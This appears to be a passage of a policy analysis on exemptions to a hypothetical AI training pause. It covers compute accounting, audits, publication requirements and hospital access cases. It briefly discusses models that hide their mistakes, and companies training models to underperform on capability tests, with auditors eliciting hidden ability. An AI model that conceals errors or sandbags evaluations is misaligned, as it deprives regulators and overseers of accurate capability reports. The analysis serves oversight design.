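- Two points are for testing and monitoring existing models. The pause doesn't forbid this, so the developer needs no exemption, but it must keep reporting the computing it uses.
- Five points are for retraining existing models so that they stop hiding their mistakes. This could also make the models more capable, so it needs an exemption.
- Three points are for training a stronger model to see whether the same methods still work on it. This fails test (d), because a stronger model is a danger to everyone, whatever the reason for building it.

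**The answer is yes to the five points and no to the three.** The developer must publish its code and results, except details that would reveal a model's design. Its log must show who started each job, which chips, code and data the job used, and any AI agents it started, as Larsen and Dean propose.

The accounts alone will not be enough. Larsen and Dean expect a 6% error even with strong auditing. If that is a share of total computing, it is nearly twice the size of this exemption, which is 3.4% of the total, and the developer could hide as much forbidden research in the error as the Regulator had openly allowed. The developer must therefore do the exempted work on a separate group of chips, where inspectors can watch it. Its other chips can serve customers over connections too slow for training, which is one of the methods Scher and colleagues suggest for telling the two uses apart. Scher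 and colleagues would also switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

Five per cent of this developer's research computing is 1.5% of the industry's, or 15% of the cap. If every developer got 5% of its own research computing, together they would use half the cap. Granting every developer the full 10% would use all of it, leaving nothing for a drug company that needed a new model.

The renewal file is much longer than the hospital's. It contains the audited log, the published work, and everything that auditors let the developer withhold, with their reasons. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, the ozone treaty's members asked countries with methyl bromide exemptions for something similar, namely yearly accounts and a national management strategy.

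The file should also show whether the retrained models have become more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring this with a standard index that includes some private tests. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests, so auditors could give the models extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability. If the results show a large gain, the Regulator should cut the exemption. Even without a large gain, the same request would take up more of the cap each year as the cap falls. If the cap falls from 10% to 8%, the developer's share of it rises from 15% to 19%.

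**If the developer instead refuses to publish**, the answer becomes no, because it no longer meets test (a). It can continue the testing and monitoring that needs no exemption, and the 1.5 points go back into the cap for others. If the developer objects that its code would help less careful rivals, the clause lets the Regulator excuse it from publishing a model's design, but a company that withholds everything keeps any gain in capability for itself.

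### Where drafters would still differ

Some children miss a diagnosis because of the pass mark in the hospital case. To prevent that, a drafter could raise the mark from 90% to 98%, and the network would get its exemption even after the new model came out. But the newest model will usually be a little better than the best released one, so almost every hospital would qualify. If 500 networks had access, each with a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one break-in would be 39%, about twice the limit. The Regulator would have to turn most of them away, and the exemptions might go to those with the best-written applications.

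Other drafters would drop the fixed threshold and let officials weigh the children's needs against the risk in each case. That is kinder in a single case, but officials would find it hard to refuse any parent, and the exemption could grow until it amounted to a general release.

The second difference is publication. The AI Futures Project prefers it but considers auditing a competitive approach. Auditors would check that the work is safety research and estimate what the company would gain by using any discoveries in its best models. This would let a developer use its newest code in the research, but the auditors would be judging work that the company understands far better than they do. With publication, any advance in capability would reach every developer, including those outside the pause. Publication still seems the safer place to start, because the auditors will have no experience at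 first.

Drafters would also disagree about the one-year limit. If 180 hospital networks had to renew every year and each request took an evaluator two weeks, the work would occupy about eight people full time. A three-year term would need fewer than three people and let hospitals plan further ahead. But a released model could catch up with the withheld one in the first year, and the hospitals would then keep a riskier model for two more years without needing it. A drafter could give three years to users with narrow access through the developer's servers, provided the Regulator repeats the comparison every year and ends the exemptions early once a released model passes.
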